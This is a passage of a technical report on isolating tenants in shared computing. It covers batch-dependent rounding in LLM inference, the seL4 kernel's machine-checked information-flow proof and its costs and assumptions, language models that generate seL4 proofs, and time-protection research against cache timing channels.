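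The graph specifies a matrix product, but not the order in which a GPU kernel adds up the terms. The proof keeps the batch's shape fixed, so it covers changes to a neighbour's data but not the neighbour's absence. The definition of noninterference in the first section removes the neighbour's requests altogether, which makes the batch smaller and can change the order of addition, and therefore the rounding.

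### Rounding that depends on the batch

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU kernel normally gives each core complete sums to calculate. If the batch is too small to keep all cores busy, the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this dependence on batch size as the main reason AI services give different answers to identical requests, even with random sampling turned off.

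The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on an SGLang server and found that this changed a smaller Qwen model's final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

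Such differences violate noninterference, but they reveal much less than a scale computed over the whole batch. Kernel selection depends on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch and the lengths of the stored texts, not on the content of other tenants' requests. An attacker could at most infer something about other tenants' load, which queueing times may reveal anyway.

Rounding could still expose a cache hit. Xin and colleagues point out that the prefix cache changes how the engine divides a request between prefill and decode, which changes how it groups additions and so how it rounds the results. The output may then differ on a hit, as it did with the OpenAI embeddings in the 2024 audit. Private caches prevent this leak too.

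### Batch-invariant kernels and their slowdown

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. *CoRun* (2026) defines this as giving a request the same output for every batch composition and every position within the batch. If $F(x; B)$ is the output for request $x$ in batch $B$, then

$$F(x; B) = F(x; B') \quad \text{for all batches } B \text{ and } B' \text{ that contain } x$$

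For matrix products, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch size. Attention over long texts is harder, because the GPU has to split the sums to be fast. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 one time and two of 500 another. With kernels that divide the work consistently, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

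Both major open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer batch invariance as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a setting that makes outputs independent of batch size and order. When SGLang introduced its version, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it slows inference.

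Later researchers have tried to keep the fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, so the engine doesn't need to switch between kernels. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, lets the batch vary but fixes the few values that determine which kernel the engine selects.

| Source | Method | Slowdown compared with the standard engine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 62% more time (42 seconds instead of 26) |
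| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM's batch-invariant kernels | More than twice the latency |
| *BlockLock* | Constant batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | 1.67 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token |

The first two results come from an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU, while Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four. Their highest figures for the existing modes come from tests in which requests arrived faster than the slowed engine could process them. Detent's figures apply when the operator has tuned it for the traffic it receives. One test took more than four times as long with settings for a different type of traffic.

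An operator can't easily offer batch invariance only to customers who ask for it. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing it reduced the throughput of the whole batch by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower kernels. LLM-42 instead generates tokens with the fast kernels, checks them using a fixed order of additions, and redoes any that differ. This gives consistent answers, but the corrections take time, so other tenants' load could instead affect how long a response takes.

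Batch-invariant kernels can't stop requests from affecting one another if the model's mathematics mixes them. Xin and colleagues assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input, and they note that a dynamic FP8 scale for a whole tensor breaks this assumption. Using batch-invariant kernels with such a scale could even help an attacker, because the kernels remove some of the random variation that hides the victim's effect on the output. Operators who process several tenants in one batch should therefore switch to per-token or fixed scales before they turn on batch invariance.

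## The seL4 information-flow proof

Küchler and colleagues can prove that a model's graph keeps users apart, but their proof assumes that the software around the graph works correctly. Researchers have proved a form of noninterference for seL4, an operating-system kernel, down to its C code. The proof covers storage channels, and it shows that such a guarantee takes a lot of work and depends on many conditions.

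An operating-system kernel is the program with full control of the processor and memory. It decides which other programs run and which memory each can reach. (It is unrelated to the GPU kernels in earlier sections.) seL4 is a microkernel, meaning it provides only basic services, such as threads, memory protection and message passing, and leaves file systems, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs. In 2013 it had 8,830 lines of C. It runs mostly in embedded and high-security systems. A talk in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) describes its use on large servers as underexplored.

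### From specification to C code

The guarantee rests on a chain of proofs, each building on the one before:

1. The abstract specification describes what every system call (a request from a program to the kernel) does to the kernel's state. By 2013 it ran to 4,970 lines in the language of Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs.
2. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what the specification allows.
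3. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, from 2011, added a proof that a program can change only what its permissions let it change, and that these permissions cannot grow beyond a fixed limit.
4. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *seL4*, proved confidentiality: a program can learn only what the system's policy lets it learn.

The link between specification and code is called refinement. Let $\mathrm{exec}_A(s, e)$ be the set of states that the specification $A$ allows after a sequence of events $e$ from state $s$, and $\mathrm{exec}_C(s, e)$ the set that the C code can actually reach. The code refines the specification if

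$$\mathrm{exec}_C(s, e) \subseteq \mathrm{exec}_A(s, e) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } e$$

The researchers could therefore prove integrity and confidentiality about the specification, which is much simpler than the C code, and carry the results over.

The developers of seL4 found 160 bugs in its C code, 16 by testing and 144 while verifying it, according to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015).

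### Partitions and the policy between them

A program on seL4 can use a kernel object, such as a thread or a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is an unforgeable reference, kept by the kernel, together with a list of permitted operations. When the system starts, one initial program holds every capability. It divides them among several partitions, sets up any channels between them, and destroys itself. The confidentiality theorem applies from that moment. A partition can hold an entire Linux system with its applications.

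In Murray and colleagues' example, partition $P_2$ can read one of $P_1$'s memory pages, and $P_1$ can send $P_2$ notifications. $P_2$ has no capability that would let it affect $P_1$. The policy is therefore $P_1 \leadsto P_2$, which means information may flow from $P_1$ to $P_2$ but not back.

Fixed rules derive the policy from the capabilities. Each partition has a set of everything it can learn about directly, including data that the kernel reads during a system call and reveals in the result. The policy allows $P_i \leadsto P_j$ if $P_i$ can change anything in $P_j$'s set. The integrity proof determines what $P_i$ can change.

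The policy can also be intransitive, allowing $P_1 \leadsto P_2$ and $P_2 \leadsto P_3$ but not $P_1 \leadsto P_3$. This is useful if, for instance, $P_2$ is an encryption program that $P_1$'s data must pass through before reaching the network program in $P_3$.

The scheduler decides which partition runs, so it can influence all of them. If a partition could also influence the scheduler, information could pass from that partition through the scheduler to all the others. The policy therefore treats the scheduler as a separate partition that may send information to every other partition but may not receive any from them.

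seL4's original scheduler did not meet this requirement, so the researchers added a new one. It gives each partition a time slice of fixed length, in a fixed order. Within a slice, it chooses among that partition's threads by priority. If none of them has work to do, the processor stays idle, even if other partitions are waiting.

### Nonleakage

The first section defined noninterference by whether L's observations change when H's inputs are deleted. That comparison makes little sense with a fixed schedule, because the schedule already reveals to every partition how many turns the others have had. Murray and colleagues instead keep the turns the same and change the data. Their property, nonleakage, requires that a partition's observations not depend on data held by partitions that are not allowed to send to it.

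To state it precisely, let $s \sim_p t$ mean that everything partition $p$ may learn about directly is identical in states $s$ and $t$. Let $\mathrm{src}(n, s, p)$ be the set of partitions from which information may reach $p$ within $n$ steps from $s$, either directly or through others. Nonleakage holds if, for all reachable states $s$ and $t$, every partition $p$ and every $n$,

$$s \sim_{\mathrm{Sched}} t \ \text{ and } \ s \sim_q t \text{ for every } q \in \mathrm{src}(n, s, p) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad s' \sim_p t'$$

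Here $s'$ and $t'$ are any states the system can reach in $n$ steps from $s$ and $t$.

The set $\mathrm{src}$ depends on the order of turns. In the encryption example, $P_1$'s data can influence $P_3$ only if $P_2$ has a turn after $P_1$ does.

Nonleakage is weaker than the purge definition because it lets a partition detect that another partition exists and has had a turn. It still hides what the other partition did in that turn, since those actions depend on that partition's program and data, which are part of the state.

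### Checking one step at a time

Nonleakage is a claim about runs of every length, so nobody can check it run by run. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, a paper from 2012, reduced it to a condition on single steps, called an unwinding condition. Let $r$ be the partition whose turn it is. For all reachable $s$ and $t$ and every partition $p$,

$$s \sim_p t, \quad s \sim_{\mathrm{Sched}} t \quad \text{and} \quad (r \leadsto p \Rightarrow s \sim_r t) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad s' \sim_p t'$$

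where $s'$ and $t'$ are now the states after one step. In words, what $p$ sees after a step may depend only on what $p$ saw before it, on the scheduler, and on the running partition if the policy lets that partition send to $p$. The researchers proved that this condition is equivalent to nonleakage, so a system that fails it does leak.

To see how the check works, suppose that $P_1$ holds a number $a$, $P_2$ holds a number $b$, and only $P_1 \leadsto P_2$ is allowed. The two take turns. On $P_1$'s turn, the kernel adds $a$ to $b$, which sends $P_2$ a message, and then adds 1 to $a$. On $P_2$'s turn, $b$ doubles.

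| Whose turn | Observer | What must match before the step | What the observer sees after it | Does it match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$ | $P_1$ | $a$ | $a + 1$ | Yes |
| $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a + b$ | Yes |
| $P_2$ | $P_1$ | $a$ | $a$ | Yes |
| $P_2$ | $P_2$ | $b$ | $2b$ | Yes |

The scheduler passes too, because the turns alternate whatever the numbers are.

These checks cover runs of any length, because each step preserves the match that the next step needs. For example, suppose two runs both start with $a = 5$, but $b = 0$ in the first and $b = 7$ in the second. After four turns, $P_2$ holds 32 in the first run and 60 in the second, but $P_1$ holds 7 in both and cannot distinguish them.

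Now suppose the kernel also reveals to $P_1$ whether $P_2$'s number was zero when the message arrived. The two starting states still look the same to $P_1$, but after one step $P_1$ has "zero" in one run and "not zero" in the other. The condition in the first row of the table fails, exposing a storage channel from $P_2$ back to $P_1$.

Real kernels can easily have such back-channels. In one of seL4's forms of messaging, the sender has to wait until the receiver is ready, so the wait reveals when that happens. The policy therefore treats any two partitions connected this way as able to send to each other. Notifications don't make the sender wait, but the kernel still has to read the receiving side's state to deliver them. Murray and colleagues had to go through every state the receiving side could be in and prove that the sender gets the same result each time. These proofs were among the hardest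 of the project.

The proof for the whole kernel has two cases. If the running partition is not allowed to send to $p$, the integrity proof already guarantees that nothing $p$ can see changes. If it is allowed to, the researchers had to show that the kernel reveals only data it is permitted to reveal. The second case took most of the effort, although software could automatically complete the proofs for many individual functions.

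The second case includes the processor's switch from one partition to the next. On Arm processors, seL4 keeps one page of memory that all threads share and rewrites it for whichever thread is running. The proof had to show that neither this page nor the processor's registers hold any data from the previous partition. The GPUs in the LeftoverLocals tests failed a similar requirement for their local memory.

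### How refinement can break confidentiality

Proving that a specification preserves confidentiality is not normally enough, because code can implement the specification correctly and still leak. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* gives the example of a random-number function whose specification allows it to return any integer, without describing how to choose it. Code that always returns a secret password stored as an integer refines this specification but reveals the password.

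A serving engine could have the same flaw. If its specification allows a newly reserved cache page to contain any numbers, an engine that leaves another tenant's keys and values in the page would meet the specification, as would one that fills the page with zeros.

The unwinding condition rules out such specifications. If $s$ and $t$ are the same state, they match in every respect, so the condition requires any two possible outcomes of a step to look the same to every partition. The random-number function fails because one outcome might be 3 and another 8. A specification that passes can leave details open only if no partition can see them.

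If the specification satisfies the condition, so does the C code. The condition covers every pair of steps that the specification allows, and refinement means that the code takes only steps the specification allows.

seL4's specification did not pass at first. In several places, the kernel made choices that programs could see using data in its own memory that the specification did not mention. Each of these was a potential storage channel. The researchers added the missing detail to the specification and then had to repair the correctness and integrity proofs to fit it.

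### What the proof cost

Murray and colleagues report the effort for each part:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | About 25 person-years |
| Integrity | 10 person-months |
| New scheduler | About 2 person-months |
| Removing visible choices from the specification | About 23 person-months |
| Information-flow proofs | About 26 person-months |

The last three rows make up the information-flow project, which took about 51 person-months over 21 months. Its proofs fill 27,756 lines, about three for every line of C, not counting changes to earlier proofs. That is roughly a sixth of the effort for functional correctness, without which it would have been impossible in this form. All the rows together come to about 30 person-years. (Estimates for the correctness proof vary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, give about 20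 person-years.)

The proof effort was spread very unevenly across the functions in the specification. By 2012, the researchers had proved confidentiality for 98% of them in under 15 person-months. The other 2% were the functions whose descriptions left visible choices open. Murray and colleagues estimate that a proof directly about the C code, rather than the specification, would have taken more than 25 additional person-years.

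### Assumptions and exclusions

The theorem holds only for systems that meet certain conditions, most of which restrict how an operator can use the kernel.

| Assumption | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time slices in a fixed order | Partitions must not influence the scheduler | One partition's unused time does not go to another |
| Channels between partitions never disappear | Deleting the last capability for an object deletes the object, which both sides might notice | The initial program stores a spare copy of each such capability where no partition can delete it |
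| Only the timer can interrupt the processor | The kernel does not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's | Drivers must keep checking whether a device has data |
| No direct memory access (DMA) by devices | A device with DMA reads and writes memory without going through the processor | The theorem does not cover GPUs or network cards that use DMA |
| A single processor core | The proof does not model cores running at the same time | Most of a server's cores would stay unused |
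| Correct hardware, start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code | They lie outside the C code that the researchers verified | An error there can invalidate the result |

The original proof also assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, reports that this assumption is no longer needed on 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V, where an automatic tool checks the compiled program against the C code.

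Timing channels are the largest class of leak that the proof does not cover. Its model includes a coarse clock that every partition may read, but not response times or processor caches. Murray and colleagues describe one timing channel that the scheduler creates. The kernel doesn't accept interrupts while it handles a system call, so a partition can delay the next one by starting a call just before its time slice ends. They thought operators could not close all timing channels on ordinary hardware and could only make them leak more slowly. Later work on time protection aims to close them.

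In 2013, developers compiled the schedule into the kernel. Start-up code outside the kernel now sets it, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 15.0.0 Release* from March 2026. For the theorem to apply, an operator must therefore get that code right, along with the rest of the configuration.

### Processors with the proof in late 2026

A proof for one processor architecture does not carry over to another, because each has its own registers and its own way of managing memory. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists what the proofs cover on each, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports more recent results. Together they give this picture:

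| Configuration | Information-flow proof |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes, completed in the second half of 2026 |
| 64-bit x86 | No, functional correctness only |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | No, functional correctness only |
| Real-time version (MCS) | No, but functional correctness complete on RISC-V |

The company Proofcraft completed the AArch64 proof, which needed new techniques because this version of seL4 supports virtual machines and floating-point arithmetic. Some of the data these features use sits in physical registers and can stay there when the processor switches to another thread. Residual data leaked from GPU registers in the same way.

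### Is the configuration too narrow?

An operator who wants the theorem's guarantee has to give up much of the efficiency of a shared server. If 100 tenants each had a partition with equal time slices, a tenant would get 1% of the processor even when the other 99 were idle. An inference engine instead puts whatever requests are waiting into one batch. The theorem also guarantees confidentiality only between partitions, so it does not protect two tenants from each other if their threads run in the same partition.

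Murray and colleagues reply that commercial separation kernels have similar restrictions. A separation kernel, often used in aircraft, makes the partitions of one computer behave like separate machines. Traditional ones offer programs no system calls once the system is set up, whereas seL4 lets programs create threads, allocate memory and exchange messages freely within their own partition. Their answer is good for an aircraft or a satellite, where the designers know in advance what will run, but weak for a cloud service whose customers come and go. Verified hypervisors, which run whole virtual machines, are an attempt to extend such guarantees to the cloud.

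### Is the machine model realistic?

The confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow, which Trustworthy Systems concedes is false. The proof is still valid, but its conclusion applies only to channels in the model.

The 2013 paper gave an example of a storage channel that the proof could miss. If someone adapted seL4 to a processor with additional registers that the kernel never reads, and forgot to clear them between partitions, the proof might still pass even though the registers would be an obvious storage channel.

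An error in how the seL4 kernel handled a register called PAR_EL1 came to light in July 2026, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed it. The error occurred when the kernel switched between threads on Arm processors with virtual machine support. With the right timing, one thread could overwrite the value another thread was about to read. On AArch64, the error dated back to version 9.0.0. It also affected verified configurations, because the proofs assume that the code for switching threads is correct. The same release fixed a flaw in cache handling, which the proofs also assume is correct. That flaw let some programs crash the entire system on 32-bit Arm.

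The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including start-up code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware. This is the project's own account, but it agrees with the project's release notes, which describe its failures in detail.

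These results support another reply by Murray and colleagues, that a security reviewer can use a proof to decide where to look. The developers did this for version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, by auditing unverified code in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation credits Anthropic with reporting several of the issues fixed in that release.

Apart from the new scheduler and one small change to simplify verification, seL4's C code stayed the same during the proof, and Murray and colleagues write that the proof made seL4 no more secure than before. They mainly learned how to use the kernel safely. For example, people who had worked on seL4 for years had not considered that deleting a capability could send a signal to another partition. Tests would be unlikely to reveal this unless someone already suspected it.

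Earlier proofs left more room for error. The proof for INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel, covered a handwritten model, with only an informal argument that the code matched it. In *seL4*, a set of notes on the literature, the researcher Reid (2020) calls the seL4 result the first really convincing proof of its kind after more than 30 years of attempts.

### The cost of upkeep, and what AI has changed

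Any change to verified code can break proofs that depend on it. seL4's proofs are now well over a million lines long, and the correctness proof for the real-time version on RISC-V took years. In *Provable Security* (2011), Klein, Murray and colleagues expected machine-checked security proofs to remain too hard for large mainstream operating systems.

One way to reduce the work is to design a kernel for automatic proof from the start. Sigurbjarnarson and others built the Nickel framework, which checks noninterference automatically and produces a counterexample when the check fails. They used it to verify NiStar, a small kernel that controls information flow, and reported a low proof burden. But the kernel must be designed around the tool, so this method does not help with an existing one.

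Language models can now write many of the proofs for seL4. Until early 2026, the best published result came from a method using GPT-4, which proved 27.06% of 340 selected theorems. In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented AutoReal, a seven-billion-parameter model that can run on local hardware. They trained it on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation, and left out the proofs of the test theorems. It takes a theorem, along with the relevant definitions and earlier results, and writes a complete proof, which Isabelle checks. It proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from all ten categories of seL4 proof.

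A month later, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) described a method that builds a proof one step at a time. A language model proposes steps, other software repairs them, Isabelle runs them, and the system discards any branch for which it finds a counterexample. Wizwand's leaderboard *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4* (2026) lists a score of 77.6% for this method. It lists 40.3% for Sledgehammer, an older tool that searches for proofs without a language model, so a good share of these theorems could already be proved automatically. The system that earlier scored 27.06% scores only 5.6% on this leaderboard, which shows that scores from different tests are hard to compare.

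Proving 77.6% of theorems reduces the effort by less than 77.6%. The remaining theorems are probably the hardest, and in all these tests people had already found the right theorem to prove, which is a large part of the work. Much of the 25 person-years for functional correctness went into invariants, which are facts that stay true at every step and that the other proofs depend on. Working out how to remove visible choices from the specification took almost as long as the information-flow proofs.

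The savings may be greater for maintaining existing proofs. When a small change to the kernel breaks a thousand proofs, the theorems and invariants mostly stay the same and only the proofs need repair. These tests measured a similar task. AutoReal is a small model, so a larger one trained the same way might do better.

Letting a model attempt the proof is also safe, because Isabelle rejects incorrect proofs regardless of who or what wrote them. But Isabelle cannot check whether the theorem covers everything that matters to the people who rely on it. It accepted the 2013 proof even though the theorem leaves out response times, and it would accept correct machine-written proofs of the same theorem too.

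## Time protection: extending the proof to timing channels

seL4's information-flow theorem leaves out response times, so two partitions that satisfy it may still communicate through the speed of the processor. Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms meant to stop this. Researchers have built and measured it, but have not yet finished proving that seL4 enforces it.

### How one program's history changes another's speed

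Processors use information about recent work to speed up later work. Caches hold copies of recently used memory. The branch predictor uses the outcomes of earlier branches to predict which instructions come next, the TLB stores recent address translations, and the prefetcher loads data it predicts a program will need. Programs can't read this microarchitectural state directly. It affects only how fast they run, so memory protection does not cover it.

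In an attack called prime-and-probe, L fills a cache with its own data, waits while H runs, and then times how long it takes to read the data again. Caches store memory in short units called lines. If H's work pushed out $s$ of L's lines, the second reading takes longer by

$$s \cdot (t_{\text{miss}} - t_{\text{hit}})$$

where the two times are those for reading a line that is missing from the cache and one that is still there. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, tried this on CVA6, a simple open-source processor with the RISC-V instruction set. When L's reading took 85,000 cycles, L could tell with high confidence that H had touched between 170 and 180 lines. Each round carried about 1.6 bits. With time slices of one millisecond, a cooperating program in H could send a 256-bit encryption key in under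 320 milliseconds.

Such attacks also work on programs that don't cooperate with the spy. Ge and colleagues reproduced one against GnuPG, an encryption program, from a different core of the same processor. The spy program monitored the part of the shared cache that held GnuPG's squaring function. A long gap between two uses of the function meant a 1 in the secret key, and a short gap meant a 0.

### Dividing, flushing and padding

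Ge and colleagues built time protection into an experimental version of seL4. They require that domains (the partitions of the earlier proof) never share hardware state that affects speed. The kernel divides such state between domains where it can, and resets the rest whenever it switches domains.

It divides the larger caches by colouring. The address of a page of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. If the kernel gives each domain pages of different colours, no domain can push out another's lines. A cache of size $S$ with $w$ places for each address, and pages of size $P$, has

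$$\frac{S}{w\,P}$$

colours. The Intel processor that Ge and colleagues used had a second-level (L2) cache of 256 KiB with $w = 8$. With 4 KiB pages, that gives 8 colours. The first-level (L1) data cache had 32 KiB and the same $w$, which gives a single colour, so the kernel can't divide it and has to flush it. The same goes for the branch predictor and the TLB.

Domains can still leak information through a shared kernel, even when the programs' memory is coloured. Each system call brings particular kernel code into the cache, where another domain can detect it. In a test with coloured programs but a shared kernel, a sender signalled by making one of three system calls or none, and the receiver learned 395 bits per second. Ge and colleagues therefore give each domain its own copy of the kernel, in memory of that domain's colours. The copies still share a little data, such as the scheduler's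 lists, and the kernel loads this data into the cache in a fixed order at each switch between domains.

Flushing creates a new channel because the processor must first write modified cache lines back to memory, which takes longer when there are more of them. On the Arm processor tested, this delay alone leaked 1.4 bits per round. The kernel closes the channel by padding the switch, waiting until a fixed time after the timer interrupt before it starts the next domain. That time must be long enough for the slowest possible switch.

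Finally, a domain could set a device to interrupt the processor during another domain's turn. The kernel assigns each interrupt source to one domain and blocks it while other domains run. This is less restrictive than the 2013 proof, which allowed only the timer to interrupt.

### What leaked before and after

Ge and colleagues tested whether one program could send information to another through each type of hardware state, and estimated how much the receiver got per round. The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit. Random noise makes the estimate positive even when there is no channel, so they also shuffled the data to find the limit of what noise alone would produce, which is shown in brackets.

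| Hardware state | Intel, before | Intel, after | Arm, before | Arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

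The Intel L2 cache still leaked clearly. At 0.05 bits per round, a cooperating sender would need about 5,000 rounds to leak a 256-bit key, or ten seconds if a round takes two milliseconds. Ge and colleagues attribute the leak to the prefetcher, which software could turn off but not reset. Turning it off reduced the leak to 0.0064 bits, still slightly above that test's noise limit of 0.0041. The Intel instruction cache was also just over its limit, but they treat any leak below 0.001 bits as negligible. Some of the Arm results are weaker evidence than they look, because those tests had noise limits of 0.054 or 0.073 bits and could miss smaller leaks.

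Colouring also stopped the attack on GnuPG, even though the spy and the victim were running at the same time.

The overhead was small for programs that take turns. Switching away from a domain took about 30 microseconds, compared with 271 on the Intel processor and 414 on the Arm one if the kernel flushed every cache. The kernel padded switches to about 60 microseconds, or 0.6% of a 10-millisecond time slice. Limiting a program to part of the cache can slow it more. While an attacking program ran alongside, the most affected Intel benchmark slowed by 5.5% with half of the cache and by 0.4% with three quarters of it. Some programs ran faster because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache.

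These tests used two domains. The Intel L2 cache has only 8 colours, so each of eight domains would have only an eighth of the cache, and a ninth would have to share a colour with another domain.

### Proving independence instead of predicting times

Nobody can calculate exactly how long a modern processor takes over an instruction, because manufacturers don't publish the details and the time can vary by orders of magnitude. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* argues that a proof doesn't need those details. Let $\mu_L$ be all the state that L's next step uses, including the relevant parts of the caches. The step takes

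$$d = f(\mu_L)$$

where $f$ is some fixed function that the proof leaves completely open. Now compare two runs that differ only in H's secret. If $\mu_L$ is the same in both, $d$ is the same too, whether a cache miss costs 50 cycles or 500. The proof therefore only has to show that H cannot influence $\mu_L$.

The paper divides L's steps into three cases:

1. An ordinary instruction uses L's own memory, which occupies L's colours in the large caches, and on-core state that the kernel flushed before L's turn.
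2. A system call runs L's own copy of the kernel. Apart from L's data, it uses only the shared kernel data, whose cache state must not depend on what H did.
3. A timer interrupt leads to a domain switch, which padding makes equally long every time.

The proof has to check ordinary facts about the kernel, such as whether it assigns colours correctly and flushes at every switch. For padding, the proof compares two clock readings. Time becomes one more value in the system's state, so researchers can use the same methods that ruled out storage channels.

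The argument covers only delays caused by shared hardware. If an encryption program takes longer with some keys than with others, its response times reveal something about the key even when it has a processor to itself. The paper suggests padding such a program's response times to an upper limit, much as Mirage delays answers at the gateway. The system's designer has to choose the limit, because the kernel can't determine how long the program may need.

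The conclusion also holds only if the hardware gives software working controls to divide or reset all state that affects speed. If a processor contains an undocumented predictor that survives a flush, the theorem remains correct but the system leaks. The processors that Ge and colleagues tested did not meet this condition. The Intel processor had no instruction to flush only its L1 caches, so the kernel had to fill them with other data, with no guarantee that this pushed everything out.

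### An instruction that clears the processor

Wistoff and colleagues added the missing control to CVA6 as a new instruction, fence.t, and tried several ways of clearing the processor's state. The table shows how much still leaked through one version of the L1 data cache, in the same units as before.

| Method | Leak per round (noise limit) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 1,629 (0.5) |
| Existing instructions only | 1,165 (0.5) |
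| Flushing caches, TLBs and branch predictors | 10.7 (1.6) |
| Also clearing smaller components found by hand | 248.4 (10.0) |
| Clearing everything except listed exceptions | 21.9 (27.8) |

The fourth method cleared more state than the third, but the channel was sometimes larger. The signal to clear reached different components at different moments, so a component that still held information could pass it to one the processor had just cleared. The last method instead clears everything in the core by default and holds the signal for several cycles. The designers list only the state that programs need to keep, such as their registers, so any component they overlook is cleared instead of leaking.

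With this method, nine of the ten results across five components and two cache designs were within the noise limit. The tenth exceeded it by 0.1 thousandths of a bit. Each limit allows for a 5% error, so this could easily be chance.

The slowest switch took 21,755 cycles:

| Step | Cycles |
|---|---|
| From the timer interrupt to the start of fence.t | 3,077 |
| Writing modified cache lines back and emptying the cache | 18,646 |
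| Waiting for unfinished memory requests | 16 |
| Clearing the rest of the core | 16 |

Almost all of the switch time goes into writing cached data back to memory. A write-through cache, which passes every change to memory immediately, doesn't need this step, so 3,700 cycles were enough for a switch. On a 1 GHz core that switches 1,000 times per second, the overhead is about 2.1% with the write-back cache and 0.3% with the write-through cache. The added hardware took up at most 0.4% of the core's area.

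Faster processors execute instructions out of order, which complicates clearing. They keep a table of where each of the program's registers currently is. The table affects speed, so it must be cleared, but clearing it loses the program's data. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) solved this on OpenC910, a commercial design, by having the kernel save the registers to memory before the table is cleared and reload them afterwards. This version needed only one new instruction, because existing ones could clear the caches and predictors. It removed the measured channels through both L1 caches and the branch history.

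They padded the sequence to 15,000 cycles and switched every 10 million. Programs slowed by 1.0% on average. The padded sequence accounts for only 0.15 percentage points of that, so most of the slowdown probably came from starting each turn with empty caches and untrained predictors. The CVA6 percentages don't include that effect.

In both studies, the researchers chose the padding from the slowest switch they had seen or expected, which doesn't prove that a slower one can't happen. A separate project is adapting a tool that calculates upper limits on execution time. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4*, the tool can now analyse the entire kernel, but its results aren't meaningful yet because it still uses placeholder values for instruction times and cache misses.

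### The 2023 theorem

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* turned the 2019 argument into a machine-checked theorem. Its hardware model consists of state that the kernel can flush, state that it can divide, and a clock. Memory reads and writes change both kinds of state in unspecified ways, a flush resets the flushable state, and padding moves the clock forward to a set time.

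The order in which a program accesses memory affects the caches, but the processor and the compiler may both change that order. The model therefore replaces the exact order with a set of "touched addresses", which contains every address the kernel might access on a domain's behalf. If the set is {1, 2}, the kernel might read 1 and then write 2, or write 2 three times, and the theorem has to hold for every such sequence. The proof still holds if the set includes addresses the kernel never accesses, provided that the whole set is within the running domain's memory. The model also assumes that the choice of sequence depends only on state the running domain is allowed to observe.

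The theorem shows that confidentiality still holds when caches and a clock are added to the system, given three premises. First, the system must already satisfy seL4's confidentiality property, slightly strengthened so that the touched addresses don't depend on other domains' secrets. Second, the touched addresses must stay within the running domain's memory. Third, every domain switch must flush and pad correctly. The researchers kept this extension separate from the existing proofs, which don't model caches, so that they could reuse most of a million lines of earlier work.

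The theorem applies to any kernel that meets its premises, but in 2023 nobody had proved that seL4 did. Once the kernel's specification tracks touched addresses, operations that previously only read data also change state, and many existing proofs relied on those operations changing nothing. The researchers were still repairing these proofs and had made little progress on the refinement proofs that connect the specification to the C code. The work also assumed a single core and domains that never communicate.

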